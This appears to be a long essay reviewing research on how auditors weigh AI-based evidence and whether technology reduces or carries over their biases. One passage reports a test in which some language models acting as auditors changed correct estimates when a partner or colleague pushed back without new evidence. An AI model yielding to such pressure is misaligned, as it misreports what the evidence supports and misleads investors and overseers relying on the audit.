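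The result also depends on which participants the researchers included. They asked participants where the firm's evidence had come from and how the bank had estimated its property values, and excluded the 29 who got either question wrong. With all 199 participants included, the one-tailed p-value rises to 0.16, which is weak evidence of an interaction. Most of the change comes from 18 people who got only the question about the bank's method wrong.

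It is reasonable to exclude people who didn't take in the case, because nobody can react to a difference they failed to notice. But the researchers dropped 12 of the 47 participants who had AI evidence and the more structured process, compared with 3 of the 50 who had human evidence and the less structured one. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, and losing a quarter of one group can undo that. The group that lost the most people also proposed the smallest adjustments. A firmer answer would need a larger experiment, since interactions are harder to detect than simple differences.

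The average discount rests on stronger evidence. Across both versions of the bank's process, auditors proposed adjustments of $16.13 million with AI evidence and $20.97 million with human evidence, and the working paper does not report that this difference disappears when the excluded participants are included. The working paper nevertheless concluded that auditors showed algorithm aversion only when the bank's process was more structured. The published abstract states the average discount first, then adds that it occurs "particularly" in one condition.

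That describes the 2019 figures better. With the less structured process, the $2.19 million gap was too small to distinguish from zero, but its confidence interval runs up to about $6.5 million, so there may well have been some aversion there too.

The published version also describes the two conditions differently. Commerford and colleagues contrast "relatively objective" inputs with subjective ones, whereas the working paper contrasted more and less structured processes. An estimate can be structured but subjective, as when a bank makes its loan officers complete a ten-step form and they fill it with guesses. In the working paper's case, the more structured process used both a fixed method and published price data, so the experiment can't show which of them influenced the auditors. If it was the data, a client could make a biased estimate more persuasive by choosing a favourable index,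 without changing the rest of its process.

### When caution about a machine is reasonable

An auditor could defend giving the AI less weight than a human specialist. A specialist can explain why one warehouse is worth less than another, and has a reputation to lose. An AI system may offer neither safeguard, and its errors may be harder to predict. The firm's approval of Amadeus doesn't guarantee that it is reliable, since firms have approved poor tools before. Rapps (2026), in *How skepticism toward AI may improve audit quality*, also suggests that the profession's doubts about AI could lead to higher standards of transparency throughout the audit process.

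The participants rated the two sources as equally objective, but had more doubts about the AI's knowledge and expertise. The interaction remained when the researchers controlled for these ratings, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.04. They concluded that the main cause was the source being a machine, not a lack of credibility. But with the same controls, the source alone explained about two thirds less of the variation in adjustments, so much of the average discount was associated with doubts about the AI's expertise.

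Such doubts are different from a dislike of machines. Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025) separates people who believe that an algorithm is less able from people who would rather not use one, however able it is. In an online experiment, participants judged answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour the human ones. They weren't auditors and had no client to face, but the result suggests that aversion to algorithms is not automatic.

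The usual reply to the case for caution is that the two sources gave identical advice. They used the same method, produced the same reports and had the same endorsement from the firm. The AI's advice was also clear on the point in dispute. With the more structured process, auditors could see that management had left out one of three price indices and that this raised its property values. They could find that suspicious without understanding how Amadeus worked, yet they discounted its advice most when the process was more structured.

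The size of the discount is also hard to justify. An auditor might think that the firm's evidence is either completely right, so the adjustment should be $28 million, or worthless, so it should be zero. To propose the average amounts, this auditor would have to give the human specialists a 71% chance of being right and the AI a 40% chance. Real auditors probably reasoned less neatly, and some may have looked for a compromise. But 40% is low for a system that the firm had approved as reasonably accurate.

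People may also interpret the same statement about accuracy differently when it describes an algorithm rather than a person. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on a human adviser more than on an algorithm, especially in financial reporting decisions. "Reasonably accurate" may sound like praise for a specialist but remind people that a machine makes mistakes. This reaction is a poor reason to treat the two differently if their error rates are the same.

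An auditor who doubts the AI should look for more evidence, for example by asking a human specialist to check a few of the property values. Those doubts are not a reason to believe the bank. But participants in the experiment had to give a figure immediately after reading the summary of the case, so those who wanted further checks could express their caution only by changing the adjustment. In a real audit, some of them might have kept the issue open. The experiment therefore shows that these auditors gave equal evidence less weight when it came from AI, but it shows less clearly what they would finally have accepted.

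### Winning the argument with the client

Auditors may also discount AI evidence because they expect the client to discount it. In the loan loss experiment, auditors given AI evidence thought they were less likely to persuade management to adjust the figure. Controlling for this belief did not change the main results, so it can't be the whole explanation. But it would matter in a real audit, where the auditor has to defend the proposed adjustment in a meeting.

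*Does Status Equal Substance?* (2024) found that high-status specialists made auditors more willing to challenge a client because they provided a strong ally. The auditors seemed to know they were relying more on the specialist's influence than on the specialist's competence. An AI system may produce an equally good valuation, but using one doesn't give the auditor the support of a senior colleague. Wu (2025), in *AI Adoption in Auditing*, also describes client attitudes as crucial to how a Chinese accounting firm adopts AI, though the thesis relies on interviews and surveys rather than on auditors' decisions about evidence.

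This pressure may help explain an apparent conflict with Peters's finding that auditors were less sceptical of an automated tool's work than of a colleague's. Trusting the tool in that experiment saved the auditor effort, whereas trusting the AI in the loan loss case would have meant a dispute with the bank. Auditors might trust a machine more when doing so makes their work easier, although neither experiment tested this.

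Clients may be less hostile to AI evidence than auditors expect. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which company managers decided how far to adjust a complex estimate after an audit. Managers whose companies used AI recorded larger adjustments when the auditor also used it. If the company did not use AI, whether the auditor used it made no difference.

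The estimate in the case was the value of a patent. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, managers at companies with AI accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person, a difference of just over $1 million. An auditor who reduces a proposed adjustment because they expect the client to distrust AI evidence may therefore be doing so unnecessarily, at least when the client uses AI itself.

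### Auditors who feel left behind

A clearer test of whether the discount is reasonable would vary something unrelated to the quality of the evidence. *Coping with changing skill requirements* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2025) did this by varying what auditors had just written about themselves.

The participants were experienced auditors from major firms in the Netherlands. When they ranked their professional skills, they mostly put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. They felt weakest in the skills their firms were promoting most. Peecher and colleagues suspected that this made the auditors defensive, because AI-based advice reminded them that their expertise might be losing value.

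In the first experiment, some auditors wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Both groups then worked on an audit case in which management had chosen a discount rate, which converts future income into a value today. A small change in the rate can change that value a lot. A business that will earn £10 million every year for ever is worth £100 million at a rate of 10%, but £125 million at 8%.

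In the experiment reported in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026), a valuation specialist told every auditor that management's rate was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion stayed the same, and the researchers varied only how much the specialist had relied on AI. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills were significantly more likely to discount the advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought less of the specialist's competence and of the quality of the advice. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not show this defensive discounting.

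That comparison could not show whether writing about strengths had increased the weight auditors gave to the AI-based advice or writing about weaknesses had reduced it. The second experiment therefore added a neutral task, in which some auditors wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the advice more weight than those who wrote about their commute, which suggests that the strengths exercise itself had a positive effect.

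Moone (2026) reports in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* that the researchers collected answers in person and on paper to prevent distractions. Participants believed that the writing exercise and the audit case were separate tasks, so they were less likely to be trying to please the researchers. Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the four researchers, told Moone that the effects "came out really strong" and were consistent in further tests.

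These experiments also weaken part of the case for caution. The advice always came from a qualified human specialist, but auditors still gave it less weight when the specialist had used more AI. As in the loan loss experiment, this favoured the client, because auditors who discounted the specialist's advice accepted more of management's aggressive estimate.

Some of the discount could still have been sensible. An auditor who has just written about weak data skills may rightly conclude that AI-based work will be hard to check. But it is harder to see why writing about accounting or analytical skills, instead of a commute, should make AI-based advice more reliable, so the second experiment is better evidence that part of the aversion comes from how auditors feel about themselves.

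The exercise, known as self-affirmation, is an appealing remedy because it is short and costs almost nothing. Peecher and colleagues recommend combining it with AI training, and Moone reports that they would also replace the word "upskilling", which implies that staff lack expertise, with "skill building". The experiments tested the writing exercise but not the change of name. Auditors did the exercise just before the case, so its effect might fade long before a real audit ends. It might also work less well once staff know what it is for.

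A more serious problem is that the specialist was right every time. Self-affirmation made auditors rely more on AI-based advice, which was an improvement because the advice was good. If the AI had used the wrong interest rates and the specialist had missed the error, self-affirmation might have made auditors more likely to accept it. To show that self-affirmation improves judgement, researchers would need to give affirmed auditors both good and bad advice and see whether they could tell the difference.

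### Later tests and auditors used to AI

Only 4% of the participants in the loan loss experiment, or about seven people, had worked with an AI system on an audit. Leaving them out did not change the results. The experiment was a good test of how auditors respond to something new, but in November 2026 Wang described audit firms as already placing AI agents in their audit workflow. Auditors who use these systems every week may not react to them as the seniors reacted to Amadeus.

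Familiarity with AI might make its evidence seem normal to auditors, or it might make them more wary by giving them examples of its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The findings on financial executives give some support to the first possibility, since only executives whose companies used AI gave extra weight to AI evidence. But auditors have to answer for the AI's output, so they may respond differently from executives who use it to run a company.

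Later experiments have found aversion in some conditions but not others. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found aversion when the specialist's explanation was less specific. *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies College of Business, 2025) describes an experiment in which, when the task was hard to predict, auditors relied more on algorithms that keep learning.

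*Trusting the Algorithm* (2025), a thesis from Radboud University in the Netherlands, is the closest thing to a recent replication. It again compared evidence from an AI system with evidence from a human specialist, and found smaller proposed adjustments when the evidence came from the AI. It also varied whether the evidence was framed positively or negatively. For example, a report might describe the same loans as 90% likely to be repaid or 10% likely to default.

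Negative framing led to larger adjustments when the evidence came from a human specialist, but to smaller ones when it came from the AI. One thesis is not enough to establish this reversal, but if other researchers find it too, it would be a practical problem for audit firms, which need auditors to take bad news about a client's figures seriously. The smaller average adjustment for AI evidence is more convincing because it matches the earlier experiment.

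No published study appears to have repeated the loan loss experiment with auditors who use AI every day. Researchers could reuse the original case, because it asks auditors whether to believe a bank that has left out the least favourable price index, and that question does not depend on the technology of 2019. They would need to recruit both regular and occasional users and record whether the regular users had seen their tools fail.

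## The view that technology reduces old biases

Auditors made predictable errors long before they had AI, so their judgements may be less biased with a tool than without one, even if the tool has faults and auditors misuse it. The auditor in the earlier example gave too little weight to a tool's correct estimate of a loan loss allowance, moving only £1 million towards it, but still finished closer to the correct figure than they would have without the tool.

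The case for this view is that software can test every transaction, produce an alternative to the client's estimate, combine evidence in a way that doesn't depend on its order, and look for evidence against the conclusion an auditor favours.

### Testing everything instead of choosing

Auditors who use their judgement to choose which items to test can choose the wrong ones. After a good strategy briefing, the halo effect may lead an auditor to test fewer items from the parts of the business that seemed well run. If software tests every transaction, the auditor no longer has to choose which ones to test.

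Random sampling also removes bias in choosing which items to test, and auditors used it long before AI. Testing every item adds protection against bad luck. If three of a company's 10,000 invoices are fake, a random sample of 59 will miss all three about 98% of the time. Catching them makes for a better audit, but an auditor who misses them this way does so by chance rather than through bias.

Full testing should therefore reduce bias only where auditors used to choose items by judgement. Even then, the data must be complete, because testing the ledger won't find a sale that nobody recorded, and the test must be able to detect the problem. The auditors must also follow up the results fairly, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Software that flags 2% of 100,000 transactions gives the team 2,000 to consider. If the team investigates only 50, it is again choosing items by judgement,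 and the halo effect can influence which alerts it dismisses.

Drones do something similar for physical stock. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Christ and colleagues in which drones and automated counting software cut the time for an inventory count from 681 hours to 19. With counts this fast, a team has less need to choose which parts of a site to visit. But the finding is about time rather than bias, and counting objects involves little of the judgement in which biases arise.

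### A rival to the client's number

An independent estimate gives auditors who might anchor on management's figure another number to start from. A model that takes management's growth forecast as an input is not independent and will reproduce much of management's optimism. Seeing the independent estimate before management's figure should also help auditors, which is close to what Kinney and Uecker recommended in 1982.

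Early experiments on whether software reduces anchoring had mixed results. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of a Marketing Decision Support System* (1998), people making marketing decisions anchored less when a program helped them identify the important variables. George, Duffy and Ahuja (2000), in *Countering the anchoring and adjustment bias with decision support systems*, tried a program that displayed warnings about anchoring, but the bias persisted. Bhandari, Deaves and Hassanein (2008), in *Debiasing investors with decision support systems*, found that decision support could reduce biases in investment decisions. Software may help more when it does part of the analysis than when it displays warnings, but the tasks differed too much to be sure. Unlike auditors, marketing managers and investors also have no client arguing for a particular figure.

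Tidwell (2011), in *An Investigation into Appraisal Bias*, tested people whose work is closer to auditing. Sixty commercial property appraisers from Atlanta valued industrial land in Wilmington, Illinois, a market none of them knew. Half used CoStar, a property database with tools for sorting and comparing sales, and the other half received the same sales information in written reports. Some appraisers in each half also saw an anonymous expert's valuation, which Tidwell had set too low or too high. The table shows the average valuations in dollars per acre.

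| Source of sales information | Low expert opinion | No expert opinion | High expert opinion | Gap between high and low |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CoStar | 91,000 | 102,500 | 103,000 | 12,000 |
| Written reports | 90,500 | 104,000 | 106,000 | 15,500 |

The low opinion had a statistically significant effect only on appraisers with written reports, and Tidwell took this as evidence that CoStar removes the bias. That conclusion is too strong, because the low opinion reduced average valuations by nearly as much with CoStar ($11,500 an acre) as without it ($13,500). Each group had only ten appraisers, and their valuations varied widely. A 95% confidence interval for CoStar's effect on the gap runs from a reduction of about $22,600 to an increase of about $15,600, so CoStar may have greatly reduced anchoring, had no effect or made it worse.

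Tidwell's reason for expecting an effect is more useful than the result. People weigh accuracy against effort, and tend to care more about effort because they notice it immediately. In experiments that Tidwell reviews, Todd and Benbasat found that decision aids could lead people to better methods if those methods took no extra mental effort. An audit tool that produces an independent estimate with one click meets this condition, while one that makes the auditor enter 40 assumptions probably doesn't. But the same convenience tempts auditors to accept the estimate without checking it.

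A newer way to challenge an anchor is to have AI assess the anchor itself. Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, asked 390 members of the German public to estimate the market prices of six used cars. In the larger of their two experiments, participants saw the seller's asking price, and some also saw a traffic light. Green meant the asking price was within 10% of an AI model's estimate of a fair price, and red meant it was more than 20% away. For example, the seller of one Opel Corsa wanted €7,500, but the model's estimate was €5,193.

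When the light was green, people's estimates were about €1,900 closer to the asking price than those of people without the light. This effect disappeared when the light was red, so Haag and colleagues concluded that the AI reduced the harmful kind of anchoring. But their figures imply that estimates made with a red light were only about €460 further from the asking price than those of people who had no help, a difference well within what chance would produce. The traffic light also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Another group saw only an explanation of how each feature of the car affected its price, and anchored about as much as people without help.

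An audit tool that marks management's estimate as reasonable or unreasonable could have the same weakness, because it keeps the auditor's attention on management's number. If the tool marks the number as reasonable, the auditor's own estimate will probably move closer to it, which helps only if the tool is right. If the tool marks it as unreasonable without suggesting another, the auditor may not know how to adjust the estimate.

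Auditors can also anchor on their own first estimates. *When can AI reduce individuals' anchoring bias* reports two experiments in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with advice from an AI. They were more likely to try to adjust when the advice was far from their first estimate, but that estimate remained a strong anchor. This complicates the recommendation to form an expectation before looking at the client's figure. The recommendation may still be worth following, because an auditor's own first estimate could be too high or too low, whereas management often has a reason to overstate profit.

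The loan loss experiment that found algorithm aversion offers some evidence about auditors themselves. Even those who discounted the AI proposed sizeable adjustments on average, so the audit firm's independent evidence probably moved them some way from the bank's figure. But the experiment could not measure how far that evidence weakened the anchor, because no comparison group saw only the bank's estimate.

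### Reading in a different order and looking elsewhere

When evidence is mixed, auditors tend to give the later items more weight. A program can avoid this by using a rule, such as Bayes' rule, that gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose an auditor starts out 60% confident that a client's controls work, which is odds of 3 to 2. One finding is twice as likely if the controls work, and a second, independent finding is twice as likely if they don't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 2 for the first finding and by ½ for the second, so the odds return to 3 to 2 even if the findings come in the opposite order. In the earlier example of human belief revision, the order of two such findings changed the auditor's final confidence by 16 percentage points.

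A tool that only presents the evidence to every auditor in the same order would not have this effect. The auditors would agree more, but they would all give too much weight to whatever evidence came last. Someone also has to give the rule sensible weights for each finding. The program will not help much if the auditor has already read the file and reached a conclusion before running it.

A tool that searches for contrary evidence should reduce confirmation bias. A finance director might say that delivery costs stayed flat while sales rose because customers began collecting their own orders. An auditor who believes this may look only for collection notes, but a tool could also search the contracts and emails for signs that customers still expected delivery. This works only if the records contain such signs, the tool looks for them even when the auditor asks only for supporting evidence, and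 the auditor takes them seriously.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, by Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how this might turn out, although it concerns the auditing of AI systems, not financial statements. In the study, 71 students probed an AI shopping assistant for harmful or unreliable behaviour. They worked for 12 minutes without help and for another 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested questions, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half had the agents first.

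The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents, and they tried an average of 3.3 different approaches, up from 2.5. In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the suggestions had helped them think of things they might not otherwise have tried, but six said the suggestions had anchored them. One noticed that their own questions began to follow a similar style after they had used a few of the suggestions.

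The students did much less of their own thinking when they assessed the results. An agent flagged a possible failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges, although only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful. In 264 of those 275, the student recorded the same type of failure as the agent. The students submitted 150 of the 160 agent-drafted reports unchanged. These were novices working quickly in a classroom, and professional auditors should be more careful. But a tool that finds contrary evidence for auditors may improve their judgement more than one that also interprets it for them.

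### Better audits and less biased auditors

Studies of real audit firms suggest that AI improves audits. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, compared US audit firms by how much they had invested in AI. An increase in investment of one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ, was associated with 0.9% lower audit fees and a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Fedyk and colleagues also interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest US audit firms, who said the main aim of using AI was to improve quality, with efficiency second.

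Law and Shen studied 648 offices of 163 US audit firms from 2011 to 2019. They treated an office as using AI once it had hired its first AI specialist, and compared its audits with those of offices that had not hired one. Serious restatements fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average rate of 3.4%, but neither restatements overall nor fees fell significantly. Most of the improvements in quality were significant only at the 10% level, which is weak evidence. An office with one AI specialist may have used little AI on any particular audit, and the data end before generative AI.

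One of Law and Shen's results comes closer to measuring a bias. Auditors must warn readers when they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. Law and Shen counted an error if a company received a warning but did not go bankrupt within 12 months, or went bankrupt without a warning. These errors fell by 0.6 percentage points, a third of their average rate of 1.8%. All the improvement came from fewer warnings about companies that survived, with no sign that auditors missed fewer bankruptcies.

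We would expect this pattern if AI had moderated the professional pessimism found in the older experiments. But a warning about a company that survives isn't necessarily a mistake. If ten companies each have a 30% chance of failing, about seven should survive, and a warning could be justified for all ten. The offices that hired AI staff may also have become less willing to issue warnings, or gained healthier clients in ways the statistical controls missed.

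Audits can also improve without any change in bias, because bias is only one source of error. Suppose anchoring makes auditors' estimates of an allowance £3 million too low on average, and random mistakes scatter the estimates around that average with a standard deviation of £4 million. The typical error, found by adding the squares of these two figures and taking the square root, is £5 million. If a new tool prevents most of the random mistakes and cuts the standard deviation to £1 million, the typical error falls by more than a third, to about £3.2 million, even though anchoring still makes the estimates £3 million too low on average.

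Restatements are also an imperfect measure of bias because they include only the errors that somebody later discovers. If the auditor, the company and the regulator all find an optimistic estimate plausible, nobody corrects it. Restatements could also fall even if auditors were just as biased as before, because auditors have more time for risky areas or because clients are more careful when they know that software will check every transaction. Investors would benefit in either case.

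### When the tool has biases of its own

The main objection to this view is that a tool can be biased too. Law and Shen describe the output of audit firms' AI models as "unbiased" because it comes from data, but they also note that firms train these models on historical data. If past auditors accepted optimistic estimates, a model trained on their work may treat such estimates as normal. A bias in a widely used tool also affects every audit that uses it.

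The best argument for this view is that a firm can test a tool far more thoroughly than a person. It can give the tool the same file hundreds of times and change one irrelevant detail, while an auditor would remember the file. If the firm finds a bias and can correct it, the correction applies to every audit that uses the tool.

Wang ran a test of this kind on nine language models acting for a senior auditor. Each of the six cases concerned one estimate in a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, management had recorded an allowance of $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons for the gap, each worth $550,000, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported an allowance of $1.4 million.

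Each model worked through each case eight times, producing 432 first estimates. Of these, 371 matched the figure the evidence supported, 36 management's figure and 23 the audit team's original expectation. Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma 4 31B and Granite 4.2 30B) produced 34 of the 36 estimates at management's figure. These models may have anchored on that figure, but they would have given the same answer if they had treated the undocumented reason as true. Wang could have told these explanations apart by running the same cases with management's figure hidden.

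Wang then had the engagement partner, a fellow senior auditor or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) dispute the 371 correct estimates without offering new evidence. They wrote that each one was too high or too low. Wang counted an estimate as swayed if the model changed it by more than $110,000 in the direction requested.

The client rarely swayed the models. When the CFO asked for a lower estimate, which would have raised reported profit, they complied in only 2 of 371 trials. Wang cites experiments in which client pressure reduced the adjustments that human auditors proposed. When the CFO hinted at a future job for the auditor, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the CFO mentioned an office move instead.

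Colleagues had more influence, mostly when they wanted higher estimates. The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the partner called them too low, in 19% when the fellow senior did, and in only 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise the figure. When the partner or the senior wanted a lower estimate, these models lowered theirs in only 10 of 538 trials. They seem to have a bias towards caution, rather like the pessimism of human auditors. This bias protects investors from inflated profits, but setting an allowance too high is also an error.

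This bias varied greatly between models. When the partner asked for a higher estimate, Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in 2% of trials and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50%. Two of the open-weight models, which firms can run on their own computers, also lowered their estimates for the partner. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 38 trials and Qwen3.8 27B in 43 of 48. An audit firm that switched to one of these models to save money or keep client data private could therefore introduce a bias that its previous model didn't have.

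Wang's test was easier than a real audit in some ways. The only pressure was one mild message, and the case files listed the evidence item by item. No human auditors did the same task, so the comparison with people relies on older studies with different cases. A model that resists the CFO's arguments offers little protection if the auditor has already given it assumptions that favour the client.

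## The view that old biases persist and work through the tool

On this view, auditors' existing biases now affect how they set up a tool and what they do with its output, and the tool itself is rarely the cause of a biased judgement. Most audit tools need a person to choose the assumptions, word the question and decide whether to follow up the result. An auditor who wants a particular answer can therefore often get it, even when the tool works correctly.

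Incentives are the most obvious cause. Challenging a client leads to an argument, extra testing overruns the budget, and a junior auditor's career depends partly on pleasing the partner. Zhou (2018), in *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment*, describes how this leads to motivated reasoning, in which auditors favour the conclusion that suits their incentives over the one the evidence best supports. Earlier research traced this to selective exposure, the tendency to look mainly at evidence for the conclusion one wants. Zhou found that auditors considered more contrary evidence after being reminded of what they valued in the work itself.

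The view predicts that two groups of auditors with the same tool and evidence will still reach different conclusions if their partners want different things, or if one group built the test and the other received it from a colleague. If so, a more accurate tool would solve only part of the problem.

### Working a formula backwards

The oldest evidence concerns a simple formula that the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, offers to auditors who choose their sample sizes by judgement instead of using full statistical sampling. In the 1999 version, the auditor divides the recorded value of the items by the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor could accept in that account, and multiplies the result by an "assurance factor" between 1 and 3. This factor comes from a table and depends on how risky the client seems and how much the auditor relies on other tests.

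Suppose a client records £4 million of supplies and the tolerable misstatement is £200,000. Dividing the first by the second gives 20. If the auditor rates the risk as "slightly below maximum" and reliance on other tests as "moderate", the factor is 2.0 and the sample is 40 items. An auditor who thinks 40 is too many can change the risk to "moderate" and the reliance to "substantial", which reduces the factor to 1.2 and the sample to 24. Both ratings are matters of opinion, so a reviewer would struggle to prove either wrong.

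In 1990 Kachelmeier and Messier tested whether auditors do this with an earlier version of the formula. Some auditors used the formula themselves. Others supplied only the inputs, without knowing how the formula would combine them, and the researchers calculated the sample size. *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors* (Farewell, 2001) reports that the samples the researchers calculated were significantly larger than those of the auditors who could see the formula. Kachelmeier and Messier concluded that these auditors had started with a sample size that felt right and worked backwards to the inputs that would produce it.

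Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen repeated the test with 149 experienced auditors and the revised formula in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance* (2001). The auditors still worked backwards, although the revised formula already gave much smaller samples than the old one. An extra worksheet for setting the tolerable misstatement made the sample sizes more consistent but did not stop auditors from working backwards.

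Both experiments inferred working backwards from differences between groups. Farewell used software to record what each auditor did, and also tested whether auditors would stop working backwards once they knew an aid well. In the main comparison, 21 of 70 auditors changed their inputs after seeing the sample size. These were 15 of the 46 who used their own firm's aid and 6 of the 24 who used the AICPA's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

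Some of these auditors may have been correcting a mistake. Farewell also found that, among auditors who said they had been dissatisfied with the first sample size, eight ended with a smaller sample, five with a larger one and eight with the same one. The average change was not distinguishable from zero. These results are better evidence that auditors adjust a tool to fit their intuition than that they adjust it to save work.

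Working backwards is also harder to spot than ignoring a tool. The auditors in Farewell's experiment came from Grant Thornton, which required a memo from anyone whose sample size differed from its aid's by 10 items or more. An auditor who changed an input could avoid the memo, and the file would show a correctly applied formula. A modern valuation model with dozens of assumptions offers many more ways to reach a preferred figure.

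### A partner's wish and a better tool

Auditors may also look for the answer their boss wants. Koreff and Perreault (2022), in *Is sophistication always better?*, tested whether a tool's reputation makes this worse. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, auditors heard that their analytics tool was more or less sophisticated than others on the market. The 84 participants were practising auditors recruited through one researcher's professional network, according to Accounting Today.

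The participants had to judge whether a client should write down its goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for a business above the value of its separate assets minus its liabilities. If the worth of the business later falls below its value in the accounts, the company has to reduce the goodwill, which also reduces its profit. Management had concluded that no reduction was necessary. The case contained planted errors and inconsistent assumptions, which implied that management had overstated what the business was worth.

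Some auditors learned that the engagement partner thought previous audits had been too sceptical, and others that the partner thought the audits had not been sceptical enough. When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors who believed their tool was more sophisticated gave too much weight to the evidence for management's valuation, but those who believed the same tool was less sophisticated did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, auditors' beliefs about the tool's sophistication made no difference.

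Koreff and Perreault suggest a halo effect, in which auditors' good impression of the tool influenced how they judged the valuation. But a halo effect alone can't explain the pattern, because an impressive tool should make the valuation look better whatever the partner wants. They also found that the partner's preference and the tool's reputation together affected how auditors expected the partner to evaluate them. Auditors with the more sophisticated tool expected more credit for reaching the conclusion the client preferred, perhaps because they thought the tool would make that conclusion easier to defend.

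The study split 84 auditors into four groups of only about 21, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, the bias depends partly on the tool. The wish to please a partner is old, but here it distorted the auditors' judgement only when they thought highly of the tool. Koreff and Perreault note that firms may promote the sophistication of their tools to overcome staff resistance. Doing so could strengthen a bias without any change to the software. It is also hard to explain by old biases alone why Peters found that auditors were less sceptical of work from a tool than of identical work from a colleague.

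### First impressions

Audit software can anchor auditors to last year's judgements before they begin work. Some audit files come with last year's evidence and risk ratings already filled in, while others start blank and auditors look up last year's work separately. *Mitigating workpaper default effects that impair auditors risk assessment accuracy* cites a 2018 study by Bonner, Majors and Ritter in which auditors given pre-filled files were more likely to keep last year's ratings, even for risks that had changed.

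An auditor who keeps an old, pre-filled risk rating after the risk has risen may test too little, and one who keeps it after the risk has fallen will waste time. Anchoring could explain why auditors keep these ratings, but so could the effort of changing them. In either case, the software only passes on an earlier human judgement. Firms probably won't go back to blank files, because pre-filled ones help to standardise their work.

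A client's technology can create a first impression too. *A Blockchain Halo?*, an experiment presented at a meeting of auditing researchers in 2021, varied whether a client planned to adopt blockchain, a type of shared digital ledger whose entries are very hard to alter. Auditors who were more aware of the technology judged management's biased projections for an unrelated part of the business more favourably when the client had such plans, and they felt readier to reach a conclusion. The plans might at most suggest that management was competent, which is a poor reason to accept a biased forecast.

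The auditors whose judgement blockchain distorted were the ones who knew more about it. This implies that the training firms give staff to help them audit new technology can cause this bias.

Campbell, Ramamoorti and Calderon, in *Automation Bias and the "Goldilocks Effect" in Auditing Blockchain*, surveyed AICPA members about audit evidence from clients that use blockchain and found that most leaned towards trusting it too much. They call this a halo effect, but it is closer to automation bias, because the respondents were trusting evidence from the blockchain itself. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered the record of a sale, but not that the customer received the goods. The survey recorded how people evaluated evidence on a questionnaire, so it is weaker evidence of what they would do in an audit than an experiment would be.

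### Tests that somebody else built

An auditor may also treat a warning differently depending on who built the test that produced it. Psychological ownership is the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. People can develop it by controlling the work, knowing it well or putting time and effort into it. Auditors who feel that a test is theirs may feel responsible for following up its results.

Li, Brazel and colleagues tested this in the experiment on inherited tests mentioned earlier, reported in *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2023). The participants were 173 auditors from four firms in the Netherlands, with an average of 4.5 years' experience. They had to decide whether a division's reported sales were plausible. Most of them saw five charts. Four fitted the reported growth in sales, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures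 such as the numbers of employees and customers. Growing sales are unusual in a shrinking business, so the combination is a warning sign of fraud.

Some auditors helped develop the charts. They wrote down what data they would use, read that they had spent many hours collecting and checking it, and drew one chart that contained no warning. They then received the same finished charts as everyone else. Other auditors were told that a colleague called Sam had made the charts, and some of them also read a memo from Sam about the work involved. All the auditors knew that the job was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close.

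The table shows how many auditors wanted more testing, and how many would pursue the warning with the client's management or report it to their own manager.

| Group | Wanted more testing | Pursued or reported the warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

The drop from 54% to 26% is unlikely to be due to chance, but with about 35 auditors in each of those groups, the true drop could be from about 6 to 50 percentage points. The difference between 37% and 21% is less convincing.

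NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* quotes Brazel describing the 34% with a memo as "substantially better" than the 26% without one. That is too generous, because the difference was not statistically significant. The memo had a much stronger effect on the other measure, more than doubling the share of auditors who pursued or reported the warning. It seems to encourage auditors to speak up, but there is little evidence that it makes them test more.

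Auditors who inherited the charts noticed the warning about as often as the others, judging by how many mentioned it when the researchers asked afterwards about inconsistencies in the data. The groups were also about equally confident that the charts were reliable, but they differed in what they did next. This pattern fits the view that old biases persist more closely than it fits the idea that auditors trust tools too much.

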